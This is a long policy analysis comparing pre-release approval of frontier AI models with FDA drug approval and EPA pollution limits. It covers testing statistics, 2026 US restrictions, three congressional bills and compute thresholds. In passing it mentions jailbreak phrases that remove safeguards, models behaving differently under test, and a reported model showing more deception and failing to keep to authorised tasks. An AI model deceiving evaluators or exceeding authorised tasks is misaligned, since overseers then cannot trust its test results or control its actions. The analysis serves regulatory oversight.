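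Drug reviewers mostly know which harms to look for. For example, doctors have long known that drugs can damage the liver, and they have blood tests that detect the damage early and data on how often it leads to a transplant or death. Regulators have no comparable list of harms for frontier AI, and the worst harms people fear from it have never happened.

Even for a harm that everyone can define, the numbers are demanding. Suppose people send a model a billion requests a day, and the regulator will tolerate at most 100 dangerous answers among them, a rate of 1 in 10 million. By the rule of three, to show with 95% confidence that the model stays below this rate, the developer needs

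n = 3 / 0.0000001 = 30,000,000

trials without a single failure. This would be impossible with patients, but software is easier to test. If 10,000 copies of the model each answered one test question a second, they would finish in 50 minutes. At $1 a question the cost would be $30 million, less than the $50 million assumed earlier for a drug's final trials.

The greater difficulty is that the rule's assumptions rarely hold for AI. The trials must be independent. If a developer writes 1,000 scenarios and rewords each 30,000 times, and the model responds the same way to every wording of a scenario, the developer has in effect run 1,000 trials and can claim only a failure rate below 3 in 1,000.

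A person or program must also recognise each failure. If the grader catches a fraction d of the failures, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(nd), so a grader that misses half of them doubles the number of trials needed to 60 million. People can check only a tiny share of so many answers, so other software would have to grade most of them. Many serious harms would also come from long tasks. If each trial gave an AI agent eight hours of work, 30 million trials would take 240 million hours of running time.

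The most important assumption is that the trials resemble real use, which is false when people attack the model deliberately. If a peculiar phrase removes a model's safeguards and appears in 1 of every billion ordinary requests, 30 million random trials have about a 3% chance of including it. An attacker searches for such weaknesses instead of choosing requests at random, keeps what works and may publish it. Once the phrase is public, the failure rate among people who use it is close to 100%, whatever the earlier trials found.

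Developers therefore also use red teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave before release. Carpenter and Ezell compare it with the stress tests that regulators run on banks, and note that testers in both fields tend to study scenarios they have already imagined. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failure to find one may only reflect the attackers' skill, their time or the access the developer gave them. Tests for dangerous abilities have the same limitation. Both kinds of evidence can justify refusing a model more easily than approving one, especially when models behave differently under test.

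Henry and Ottaviani's break-even point for approval is also hard to apply to AI. If a bad AI model could do 1,000 times as much harm as a good one does good, the regulator would need to be 99.9% sure that a model was good. Current tests cannot support a figure that precise. The benefit of a good model is hard to estimate too. The FDA weighs a drug's benefit for the use on its label, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and the skill that helps one customer repair a security flaw can help another exploit it.

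Carpenter and Ezell think that the lack of large samples and well-defined risks is perhaps the most important obstacle to approving AI models before release. They also warn that a regulator should not automatically choose the most restrictive response just because it can imagine a catastrophe.

### Tests and models out of sight

A drug trial is hard to hide because the company registers the drug with the FDA before testing it on people, and hospitals and outside statisticians take part. An AI developer can run its tests on its own computers with its own staff, and may not write down everything a regulator would want to know. It could also repeat a test until the model passed. If an unsafe model has a 1 in 40 chance of passing a test by luck, its chance of passing at least once in 40 independent attempts is 1 − (39/40)⁴⁰, or about 64%. A regulator that saw only the successful attempt would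 be misled, so developers would need to register tests in advance and report all results.

Unapproved drugs are hard to sell, partly because health insurers will not normally pay for them. AI has no equivalent of the insurer, but training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data-centre operators could notice and report it. Fine-tuning takes far less, so a regulator could miss a dangerous modification even if it knew about every large training run.

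Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can modify the model, and the regulator can neither see the changes nor recall the copies. Approval before release matters most for these models because it is the regulator's last chance to intervene. The tests would have to cover the modified versions skilled users could make, including ones with the safeguards trained out. Approval would also be harder to enforce for foreign models. AI Now points out that the FDA can have border officials detain a suspect drug automatically, but no border official handles a model that Americans download from abroad.

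AI can also harm people who never chose to use it. The direct risks of a drug fall mainly on the patient, who can read the label and ask a doctor, whereas a cyberattack harms people who never agreed to the risk and who may live in a country whose government had no part in the approval. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think common minimum rules across countries would matter far more for AI than for medicines. The regulation of vaccines and other biological products, some of which can spread infection, is a precedent within medicine. In the United States these products needed something like approval from 1902, decades before ordinary drugs did.

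### The restrictions of 2026

In 2026 the United States began to restrict the release of AI models, although no law required approval. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, traces the change to April, when Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had powerful hacking abilities. An executive order of 2 June disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The White House also said there would be no "FDA for AI", but Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called for an approval process like the FDA's.

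On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model, and the public lost access to both. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. In early August the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for frontier models but did not publish it.

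The Center for American Progress calls the result a de facto licensing system. It allowed releases to be vetoed, as approval regulation does, but had no published tests or standards. The FDA's veto is useful because it gives companies an incentive to produce good evidence. A company that does not know the standard loses that incentive because it cannot plan its research to meet it. Henry and Ottaviani's argument for announcing a standard in advance is especially strong here.

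Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives one political party early access to a new model and denies it to the other, or holds back one company's product while a competitor's goes on sale. The Center distrusts the administration that acted against Mythos, but accepts that the action may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and court review.

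The episode showed that a government review could be short. OpenAI waited 12 days between its limited release and the reported clearance, while an FDA review takes 6 to 10 months. It is impossible to judge how good the review was without knowing what officials examined.

Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that in September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of its own test results. The model had fallen short of the company's standards for behaving as intended: it showed more deception and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. This is good evidence that testing before release can find faults serious enough to stop a product. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, and a competitor with similar results could have released its model.

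The day after that report, according to Lau and colleagues, leading AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump, who had called AI safety warnings a "hoax" earlier that month. By December the White House was asking for more, and its "SI Force" gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter *Transformer*.

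### Three bills in Congress

Congress moved more slowly. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in mid-September that Senate negotiators wanted a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Later that month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other safety bills. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

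By early December, members of Congress had written three stronger proposals. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had drafted the SAFE AI Act, and Representative Lori Trahan had revised her FRONTIER Act of July. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would organise evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

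| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| Condition for release | The government's approval | Meeting government safety standards | No binding federal safety standards |
| Power to block | A model without approval stays off the market | The Commerce Secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | The government can block a dangerous model |

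Only the MONITOR Act would create full approval regulation. Under that Act, a model would stay off the market while the regulator was undecided, so the developer would have to supply convincing evidence. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to find a reason to intervene. This difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, which will probably happen often.

A deadline can greatly weaken a pre-release test if developers may release their models when the regulator misses it. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised an earlier proposal under which CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model but could not block it, and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed a deadline. The 60-day limit in American drug law created a similar weakness until 1962. Under such a deadline, an understaffed agency would let models through without making a decision. CAISI's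 appropriation was $15 million in mid-2026, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), which proposed raising it to $100 million a year.

The bills also differ on who should produce the evidence. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), which covers the July version, describes a Commerce official who would license and oversee verification organisations. These organisations would check developers but, unlike a self-regulatory organisation, would not write binding rules. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that a private testing industry would have to start from nothing. With only about five developers to examine, government testers might be faster and more independent, but the government would have to compete with the developers for skilled staff.

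Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies. The SAFE AI draft goes furthest in this direction, since its government evaluators would test a model before the developer used it internally as well as before release. It is also the only one of the three bills that directly covers the speed of development. Under it, CAISI could require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or the resources that go into them, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Drug law has no equivalent, because the FDA does not limit how quickly a company discovers new drugs.

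The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) further lists civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, and most other measures 18 months after the bill became law.

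A power to block also needs a definition of danger. The July bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Trahan, defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model would contribute to one of several kinds of incident, such as the release of a biological weapon. The incident had to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called that version "a visibility bill at heart", because it relied mainly on audits and incident reports and kept its emergency power in reserve. A threshold based on casualties or damage keeps ordinary product faults away from the regulator. It would also exclude a fault that did modest harm to each of millions of people, unless the total harm came from a single incident.

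### The case against approval

Delay is the most obvious cost. A late heart drug hurts people with heart disease, but a late general-purpose model holds back every business and laboratory that would have used it. Suppose the new model is worth b dollars a week more to its users than the model they already have, and the review takes T weeks. Suppose also that the review reduces the probability of a disaster costing H dollars by Δp. It is worthwhile if

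Δp × H > b × T

If releasing a model would bring gains of $1 billion a week, a ten-week review costs $10 billion. The review would be worth that cost if it lowered the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by more than one percentage point. Nobody knows the real values, and people who disagree about approval often disagree about how much review would lower the chance of disaster. Critics doubt that present tests would catch the dangerous models, while supporters consider the possible disaster so large that even a modest reduction in its likelihood is worth the wait.

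The size of b is also debatable. Customers keep the existing model during the review, so they lose only the improvement, and a limited release like that of GPT-5.6 lets some of them use the new model early. But some new models help to defend against the misuse of older ones, and holding those back reduces safety as well as costing money.

The second objection is that approval favours large firms. Carpenter and Ezell note that smaller organisations are less likely to have the resources for rigorous compliance and reporting. The usual reply is that requiring approval only above a high threshold would exempt small developers, since few companies can afford to train a frontier model. That answers the objection for now, but it would fail if training became cheap. Regulators would then have to choose between examining many small firms that could barely afford the process and leaving capable models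 outside it. The case for approval also relies on the concentration that worries its critics, because having few firms makes the industry feasible to supervise.

Libertarian critics would rely on self-regulation, existing duties of care and lawsuits instead of approval. Carpenter and Ezell reply that a country can have both approval and lawsuits, as it can in medicine and other fields. Lawsuits deter a company only up to the amount it can pay, and the damage from a large enough disaster would exceed that. Fines have a similar weakness, since AI Now finds that existing penalties amount to "little more than a budget line" for the largest technology firms. Being unable to sell its newest model would cost a company more than these fines.

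Some people who accept approval in principle think it is too early to require it. American drug regulation developed over the better part of a century, alongside advances in statistics and pharmacology. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that registration and reporting rules could teach regulators how to define and test frontier models before they have to decide whether to block one. A 2025 Senate bill, whose text is on Congress.wiki, took this approach by using the results of a testing programme to inform later recommendations on standards and licensing. Carpenter and Ezell also recognise that a country learning gradually might not recover from the first disaster it learned from. The SAFE AI draft partly addresses this concern by introducing emergency powers well before its routine tests.

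Strict rules in one country could also drive developers to another. Drug regulation gives some reason to doubt that governments would compete to have the weakest rules. European countries long required less evidence than the United States did, but they moved towards the American standard, and many observers now consider Europe stricter.

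## How environmental agencies set limits

Each of the three bills in Congress would create a regulator with the power to block a model, but that regulator would still have to decide how much risk is too much. Environmental agencies make that decision routinely. They usually set limits that firms must stay below, such as a concentration in drinking water or a rate of emission from a chimney, and ban few substances outright.

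### Four steps from hazard to risk

By the 1970s laboratories could detect chemicals at a few parts per billion, and research had begun to link low doses to cancer. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay that draws lessons for AI from this period, describes how four American agencies, including the EPA and the FDA, reached very different estimates of risk from the same studies because they made different assumptions about the effects of low doses. A 1958 law, the Delaney Clause, made matters worse by forbidding any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. When the FDA used it against artificial sweeteners, critics objected that the laboratory rats had eaten unrealistic amounts. Both companies and public interest groups sued the agencies.

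At Congress's request, a National Research Council committee wrote *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), now known as the Red Book. The committee divided risk assessment, the scientific estimate of how likely and how severe a harm is, into four steps. The University of Texas at Austin's *Federal Risk Assessment Paradigm* phrases each step as a question, and the table applies these questions to a chemical and to an AI model.

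| Step | A solvent in drinking water | A frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Can it damage the liver? | Can it help an amateur make a pathogen? |
| Dose-response assessment | What share of people fall ill at each daily dose? | How much does the chance of an attack rise as the model improves? |
| Exposure assessment | How much of it do people drink? | Who can use the model, and with which safeguards? |
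| Risk characterisation | How many extra illnesses will there be? | How many extra attacks are likely? |

The committee separated these questions from the decision about what to do, which it called risk management. Choosing a response, in the words of the National Academies, "necessarily requires the use of value judgments" about which risks are acceptable and which costs are reasonable, and toxicologists have no special authority on either. Officials who mix the two tasks may adjust the science to suit the policy they want and then claim that the science required that policy. The committee wanted each agency to keep the tasks distinct but advised against assigning them to separate organisations, because the people who estimate a risk and the people who decide whether to accept it need to keep talking to each other.

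An agency's leaders determine whether the tasks stay separate. For nearly forty years, an EPA programme, the Integrated Risk Information System, produced the government's main assessments of individual chemicals. According to *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, the agency's deputy administrator has told staff to stop using it and has given the assessment work to the policy offices.

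### Calculating a safe dose

Suppose a factory's solvent will reach drinking water. Researchers feed the solvent to groups of 50 rats every day for two years, at doses of 0, 1, 5 or 25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The rats on 25 milligrams develop liver damage, but those on 5 do not. Toxicologists call 5 milligrams the "no observed adverse effect level", the highest tested dose without visible harm.

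People may be more sensitive than rats, so the toxicologists divide by 10. Infants or sick people may be more sensitive than the average person, so they divide by 10 again:

5 / (10 × 10) = 0.05 milligrams per kilogram per day

The EPA calls the result a reference dose. For a 70-kilogram adult, it is 3.5 milligrams a day. If that adult drinks 2 litres of water a day, and the regulator reserves 80% of the allowance for food and air, the limit for water is 3.5 × 0.2 / 2 = 0.35 milligrams per litre. The regulator divides the dose by further factors of up to 10 when the evidence is weaker, for example if the study lasted only three months or if even the lowest dose tested did harm.

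These factors of ten are default assumptions rather than measurements for this solvent, and they let an agency act before the missing research exists. The starting figure is also uncertain because it depends on the size of the study. By the rule of three, finding no harm in 50 rats rules out only harms that would affect more than about 6% of rats, so a small study tends to yield a higher "safe" dose than a large one.

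For many substances that cause cancer, regulators assume that no dose is entirely safe and that the added risk is proportional to the dose. Suppose 10 milligrams of a chemical gives tumours to an extra 10% of rats, while none of the 50 rats given 1 milligram develops any. Dividing that 1 milligram by a safety factor of 100 would give a limit of 0.01 milligrams. If risk is proportional to dose, however, each milligram adds a risk of 1%, so a regulator who will accept one extra cancer per million people must set the limit at 0.0001 milligrams, which is 100 times lower.

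The experiment cannot show which of the two is correct. If it is the straight line, 1% of rats on 1 milligram would develop tumours, and a group of 50 would still have a 60% chance of having none. Testing directly for a risk of one in a million would take about three million rats. The Red Book committee accepted that agencies had to fill such gaps with assumptions, and asked them to state the assumptions openly.

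The choice of assumption therefore largely determines the limit. American regulators have used the straight-line assumption for radiation since the 1950s, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected petitions to abandon it in 2021. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to reconsider it and to adopt fixed limits within 18 months. His order was one of four meant to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050, and it cited no supporting evidence, according to *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*

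### Three ways to choose the limit

An agency with a perfect dose-response curve would still have to decide where to set the limit. Suppose 50 factories emit a gas that damages lungs at concentrations above about 7 units, and economists have estimated the effects of four possible limits.

| Limit | Yearly cost to factories | Yearly value of illness prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 units | $10 million | $100 million | $90 million |
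| 20 units | $40 million | $160 million | $120 million |
| 10 units | $150 million | $200 million | $50 million |
| 5 units | $500 million | $210 million | −$290 million |

A health-based standard, which protects people regardless of cost, would set the limit at 5 units. That leaves a margin below the lowest harmful level, although tightening the limit from 10 to 5 units costs $350 million and prevents only $10 million of illness. Under a cost-benefit rule, the limit would be 20 units, where the net benefit is largest, even though some illness would remain. A technology-based standard is based on what the best existing factories achieve rather than on the figures in the table, so if those factories average 10 units, the limit is 10.

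The wording of the statute determines which method an agency may use. The Clean Air Act tells the EPA to set national air quality standards that are "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". Industry groups argued that the agency should also weigh costs, but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001). The Congressional Research Service summarises the holding as requiring the EPA to consider only health effects when it sets these standards. States can weigh costs later, when they decide which factories and vehicles must cut their emissions to meet the standards.

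A firm statutory basis can help a limit outlast the administration that set it. In 2024 the Biden administration tightened the national standard for soot. In June 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected challenges to the standard from Republican states and business groups, as well as the Trump administration's request to cancel it, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Preserves Biden-Era EPA Soot Rule*.

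Different statutory wording can lead to the opposite result. Congress told the EPA to regulate toxic emissions from power plants only if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary". In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the agency had to consider cost before making that finding.

### The average of the cleanest factories

Congress once tried health-based limits for hazardous air pollutants, such as mercury and benzene, and gave them up. Many of these substances cause cancer and have no known safe dose, so a strict reading of the 1970 law would have required zero emissions and closed whole industries. The EPA hesitated, and in twenty years it regulated only seven pollutants. In 1990 Congress listed 189 pollutants and ordered the agency to start with technology-based limits. The resulting rules scored highest among the EPA regulations ranked by Anderson-Samways and colleagues.

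The 1990 law contains a formula. In an industry with 30 or more sources of pollution, the limit for existing sources must be at least as strict as the average of the best-performing 12%. In a smaller industry, it must match the average of the best five. For the 50 factories above, 12% is six factories. If the cleanest six emit 4, 6, 8, 10, 14 and 18 units, the limit is

(4 + 6 + 8 + 10 + 14 + 18) / 6 = 10

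Two of the six cleanest factories would have to improve, along with nearly all the others. Lawyers call this average the "floor" because the EPA may set a stricter limit after considering cost, but not a looser one. A new factory must match the best-controlled similar source, here 4 units.

The formula doesn't need a dose-response curve, but it also doesn't ensure that 10 units is safe. The law therefore requires two kinds of later review. After eight years, the EPA checks whether the remaining emissions leave an "ample margin of safety". At least every eight years, it also checks whether better controls have become available. The two can lead to different conclusions. In 2024, the Biden administration concluded that the limits on mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants already protected health sufficiently, but it tightened them because technology had improved (Harvard Environmental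 and Energy Law Program [Harvard EELP], 2026).

President Trump issued a proclamation exempting nearly a third of the country's coal plants from the tighter 2024 limits, according to Mealey's *EPA Repeals Air Emissions Rule; Suit Challenging Exemption Proclamation In Limbo* (2026). On 20 February 2026, the EPA announced that it had repealed the 2024 amendments altogether (EPA, 2026).

### No dose-response curve for AI

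A health-based limit for frontier models would need a level of capability below which serious harm does not occur, and nobody has found one. It is also unclear what would count as the dose. A test score is the obvious candidate, but it can't be meaningfully divided the way toxicologists divide a dose. Suppose a model that correctly answers 40% of questions on handling dangerous viruses turns out to give an attacker real help. Dividing by 10 gives a score of 4%, but nothing suggests that a model with that score is a tenth as dangerous, since it might be useless to the attacker or might supply the one step the attacker was missing.

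Toxicologists can also assume that a rat's liver works much like a person's, and that both will work the same way next year. AI evaluators cannot assume such a stable relation between small models and large ones, or between laboratory test results and what a determined criminal could do with a model. The other steps of risk assessment are more feasible. Evaluators can identify hazards by testing whether a model performs a dangerous task at all, and developers know how many people use their models. Without the dose-response step, evaluators can establish that a danger exists and that many people could exploit it, but they cannot estimate how many casualties to expect.

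Cost-benefit limits need the same missing curve, as well as a dollar value for each outcome. In *Rules for Robots*, a 2023 paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which generally opposes regulation, Broughel treats the lack of evidence as a reason for restraint. He quotes William Reilly, a former head of the EPA, who called hasty rule-making "Ready! Fire! Aim!" Broughel asks for proof that a problem exists and that the proposed rule would solve it. This is a fair demand for harms that leave a record, such as discrimination in hiring, but for a catastrophe that has never happened, it means waiting for the first one. Hazardous air pollutants went largely unregulated for twenty years under a law that required more certainty than the science could supply.

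*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* argues that the missing science matters for smaller harms too. Its title refers to PFAS, a family of synthetic chemicals found in raincoats and food packaging. Around 1961, toxicologists at the chemical company DuPont noticed that low doses seemed to enlarge the livers of rats. The company suppressed this and later evidence, and the chemicals had reached water supplies and people's blood before public research caught up. The essay suggests that AI may do similar harm in small amounts. For example, a hiring program that always ranks certain applicants slightly lower may do as much damage over a career as one that rejects them outright, but it is harder to notice, and no single victim could prove the harm.

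The comparison is strongest on who holds the evidence. Like DuPont, an AI developer sees signs of trouble in its own data first and has a financial reason to keep quiet. The comparison is weaker on persistence. PFAS are called "forever chemicals" because they stay in soil and blood, but a company can switch off a model it runs itself, and only published weights persist in a comparable way. Other differences acknowledged in the essay are that the number of chemicals is reasonably finite, whereas a minor change can make a model much less safe, and that limits on a system that produces text can restrict free expression.

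Researchers might be able to draw a dose-response curve for cumulative harms. They could relate hours spent with an AI companion to later depression, much as they relate years of exposure to a solvent to liver disease. They would need usage records that only the companies have, and would have to allow for the possibility that lonely people use companions more.

### A floor set by careful developers

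A regulator can set a technology-based floor without a dose-response curve, because it can observe what the most careful developers do even if it doesn't know how much risk remains. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already publish safety policies that a regulator could compare.

The Clean Air Act's formula would work badly, however, because there are so few developers. With roughly five frontier labs, the average of the best five is the average of the whole industry. Suppose a common set of attacks gets past the five developers' safeguards 1%, 2%, 3%, 8% and 16% of the time. The limit would be the average, 6%, which three of them already beat and which is six times the best developer's rate. The rule for new factories suits AI better. If the law treated each new model as a new source, the model would have to match the best-controlled similar one, and the limit would be 1%.

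A regulator would still have to include usefulness in the comparison, because a developer could reach 1% by making its model refuse half of all harmless questions. Manufacturers have complained that the EPA sets each pollutant's floor from a different group of factories, which can produce a set of limits that no factory has met. Limits for AI could have the same problem, because the developer with the best defences against misuse may not be the one that best protects its weights from theft.

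The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed something close to this in August 2026. Under ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, each large developer would publish a safety framework covering five kinds of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- cyberattacks
- automated AI research
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control over the model itself

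A federal regulator would set minimum standards for these frameworks and raise them on a fixed cycle. It would draw on the developers' published commitments, technical analysis by CAISI, independent research and the findings of its own examiners.

ARI rejects "averaging industry custom", though, and leaves the level to the regulator's judgement. The regulator would consider what developers have shown to be feasible, but could set the floor higher. Environmental law has a precedent for this. In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut their main pollutants by 90% within about five years, although no proven device could do it. The carmakers missed the original deadlines, but by 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters.

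The blueprint also forbids backsliding, so a regulator could relax a technical requirement only if the public kept at least the same margin of safety. This rule would work for a plain commitment, such as having outsiders test every new model. It would be much harder to apply when a developer wants to replace one safeguard with another that it considers just as good, because measuring the margin would require the missing dose-response curve.

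Basing a minimum standard on the best performer gives firms a reason to agree not to perform too well. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the country's four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled without admitting that they had. Five AI developers could reach a similar agreement more easily than 50 factories. ARI's use of independent research partly guards against this, because the regulator could then require a safeguard that no developer had adopted.

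### New chemicals and new models

Environmental agencies set limits on a substance after someone has studied it. The United States and the European Union differ on who must study new chemicals.

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left about 62,000 existing chemicals on the market without review. A company that wants to make a new chemical must notify the EPA at least 90 days ahead and send the safety data it has, but the law prescribes no basic set of tests. Before 2016, the company could start production if the EPA did not act within the review period. To order more tests, the EPA generally had to show that the chemical might be dangerous or that many people would be exposed to it, which was difficult without the tests. A 2016 amendment made testing orders easier to issue and required the EPA to reach a finding on each new chemical before production starts.

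The European law puts the burden of supplying safety data on the company, under the heading "no data, no market". Anyone who makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it with a file of safety data, and the law requires more tests at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. It covers old chemicals as well as new ones. The European Chemicals Agency does not approve substances when it registers them. It checks that each file is complete but examines only a fraction of the files in depth, so a company can register poor data and keep selling.

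| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence before sale | Whatever the company has | A set of tests that grows with tonnage |
| Old chemicals | Exempt at first, reviewed gradually | Same registration duty, phased in by 2018 |
| Agency's decision on a new chemical | A finding on risk, required since 2016 | None for ordinary registration |

A rule that requires AI developers to report only the results they already have would reward those who avoid testing. A company that never examined whether its model could help with biological weapons would have nothing to report. A "no data, no market" rule removes that advantage, and a regulator could adopt it before it knew enough to set any limit. But requiring companies to submit data would not by itself have exposed DuPont, which had the data and withheld it. American law already required companies to report evidence of substantial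 risk, and in 2005 DuPont paid $16.5 million to settle the EPA's claims that it had failed to do so, more than forty years after its toxicologists' first findings.

### Training compute as a proxy

European law uses tonnage to decide how much testing a chemical needs because tonnage is easy to measure and roughly indicates how many people will come into contact with the chemical. Tonnage is only a proxy for risk, since a few kilograms of a nerve agent are more dangerous than a thousand tonnes of chalk.

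AI laws use training computation in the same way. Engineers estimate it before a training run as roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of word fragments it trains on. A model with a trillion adjustable values and 17 trillion fragments takes about 10²⁶ operations. ARI would regulate developers that have trained or begun training a model at that level and that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of ARI's threshold.

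A compute threshold exempts small firms entirely, and it uses a figure that the developer knows before training starts and an outsider can check against chip purchases and electricity bills. But it is a poor limit on danger, and it gets worse with time. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that would have taken 10²⁶ operations would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ after three years, and the threshold would have to fall eightfold to keep covering it.

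ARI calls compute an imperfect proxy and would have the regulator review the threshold on a fixed cycle. But it wants the reviews to keep "coverage focused on the frontier itself". To cover only the frontier, the threshold would have to rise as the largest training runs grow, whereas it would have to fall to keep covering models that reach a fixed level of danger. The requirement of $100 million in spending would also exempt a small company that reaches a dangerous ability cheaply. ARI would eventually replace compute with a definition based on capabilities, once CAISI can help to make one workable.

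Companies can also game a proxy, as Volkswagen did when it cheated on emissions tests. An AI developer could train a model with just less compute than the threshold and then improve it by other means, such as training it on a larger model's answers or letting it reason for longer over each question. Compute is therefore more useful for deciding which developers a regulator should examine than for deciding which models are safe.

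### Decades between evidence and limits

Environmental agencies often take longer to set a limit than large language models have existed. The EPA set its first national limits on PFAS in drinking water in 2024, about 63 years after DuPont's tests on rats. It banned most uses of asbestos in 1989, lost in court two years later because it had not shown that a ban was the least burdensome solution, and did not issue another asbestos ban until 2024. Law360's *DC Circ. To Decide If EPA Needs Stricter Incineration Rules* describes a pending case in which two environmental groups argue that the agency has refused for 25 years to regulate every type of incinerator that the Clean Air Act covers.

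Some of the delay comes from the effort to be precise. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* recounts the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's criticism that risk assessment moved a political fight into technical language and that the search for better numbers could become a permanent excuse for inaction. Much of the rest comes from lawsuits, because an agency that expects a challenge to every rule compiles thousands of pages of justification in advance.

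AI regulators could not work at this pace, since even a rule that took two years to make would come several generations of models too late. The 1990 switch to technology-based limits suggests that they could instead require good practice, which an agency can describe long before it can quantify risk. ARI adds an emergency power for dangers that arise between reviews. An official could halt a model's development, internal use or release at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

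### Old statutes and new risks

Congress wrote most American environmental law in the 1970s and has rarely updated it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rebuilding Environmental Governance* counts the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments and the 2016 chemicals law among the last major changes to core environmental statutes. Agencies have therefore had to fit new problems, especially greenhouse gases, into old wording.

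In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. *GHG Standards Repeal* (Johansson, 2026) explains that the EPA then had to regulate vehicle emissions of these gases if it found that they endangered public health or welfare. The agency made that "endangerment finding" for six gases in 2009, and it based federal climate rules for cars, power plants and oil wells on that finding or similar ones.

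Later rulings limited how broadly an agency may interpret an old law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected the approach of an EPA plan that would have cut emissions by shifting electricity generation from coal to cleaner sources. Under the Court's "major questions doctrine", an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for a decision of great economic and political importance. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended judicial deference to agencies on ambiguous statutes, leaving judges to decide the best reading themselves.

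On 12 February 2026 the EPA rescinded the endangerment finding and all the vehicle standards that rested on it. According to Harvard EELP, the agency argued that the Act does not cover pollutants without direct local or regional effects, that emissions from new American vehicles are too small to matter, and that regulating them is costly and futile. The agency's 2025 proposal had also argued that climate science was too uncertain, relying on a report by five outside scientists the Energy Department had chosen. In January 2026 a federal court declared that this group had violated legal requirements for open meetings, open records and fair balance. The Red Book's distinction between science and policy is hard to maintain when officials choose scientists for the conclusion they need.

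The rescission took effect on 20 April (Chemnick 2026, *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*). In September the EPA also repealed most of its 2024 carbon limits for power plants, which it said would save $310 billion by 2047 (Jones 2026, *EPA Power Repeal Tests Clean Air Act Limits*). The agency cited *West Virginia v. EPA* as one reason, and proposed to give up all its authority over greenhouse gases from power plants (Center for Biological Diversity 2026, *Trump EPA Proposes Repeal of Power Plant Endangerment Finding*). States, health organisations and environmental groups sued over both repeals. By 8 December 2026 the courts had not reached a final decision on either, Johansson reported.

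*Loper Bright* could weaken the EPA's position, since judges owe an agency no more deference when it disclaims a power than when it asserts one. If the courts accept that the Act never covered greenhouse gases, later administrations could not restore the rules without Congress. Courts have dismissed many lawsuits against large emitters because federal regulation displaced them, but Mondaq's *The Future of Climate Change Regulation and Litigation After EPA's Repeal* expects that defence to fail if the EPA has no authority over greenhouse gases.

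An AI regulator that relied on existing statutes could face the same challenges. For example, a developer contesting an order like the export controls of June 2026 could argue that Congress never clearly authorized export officials to decide which models Americans may use in the United States.

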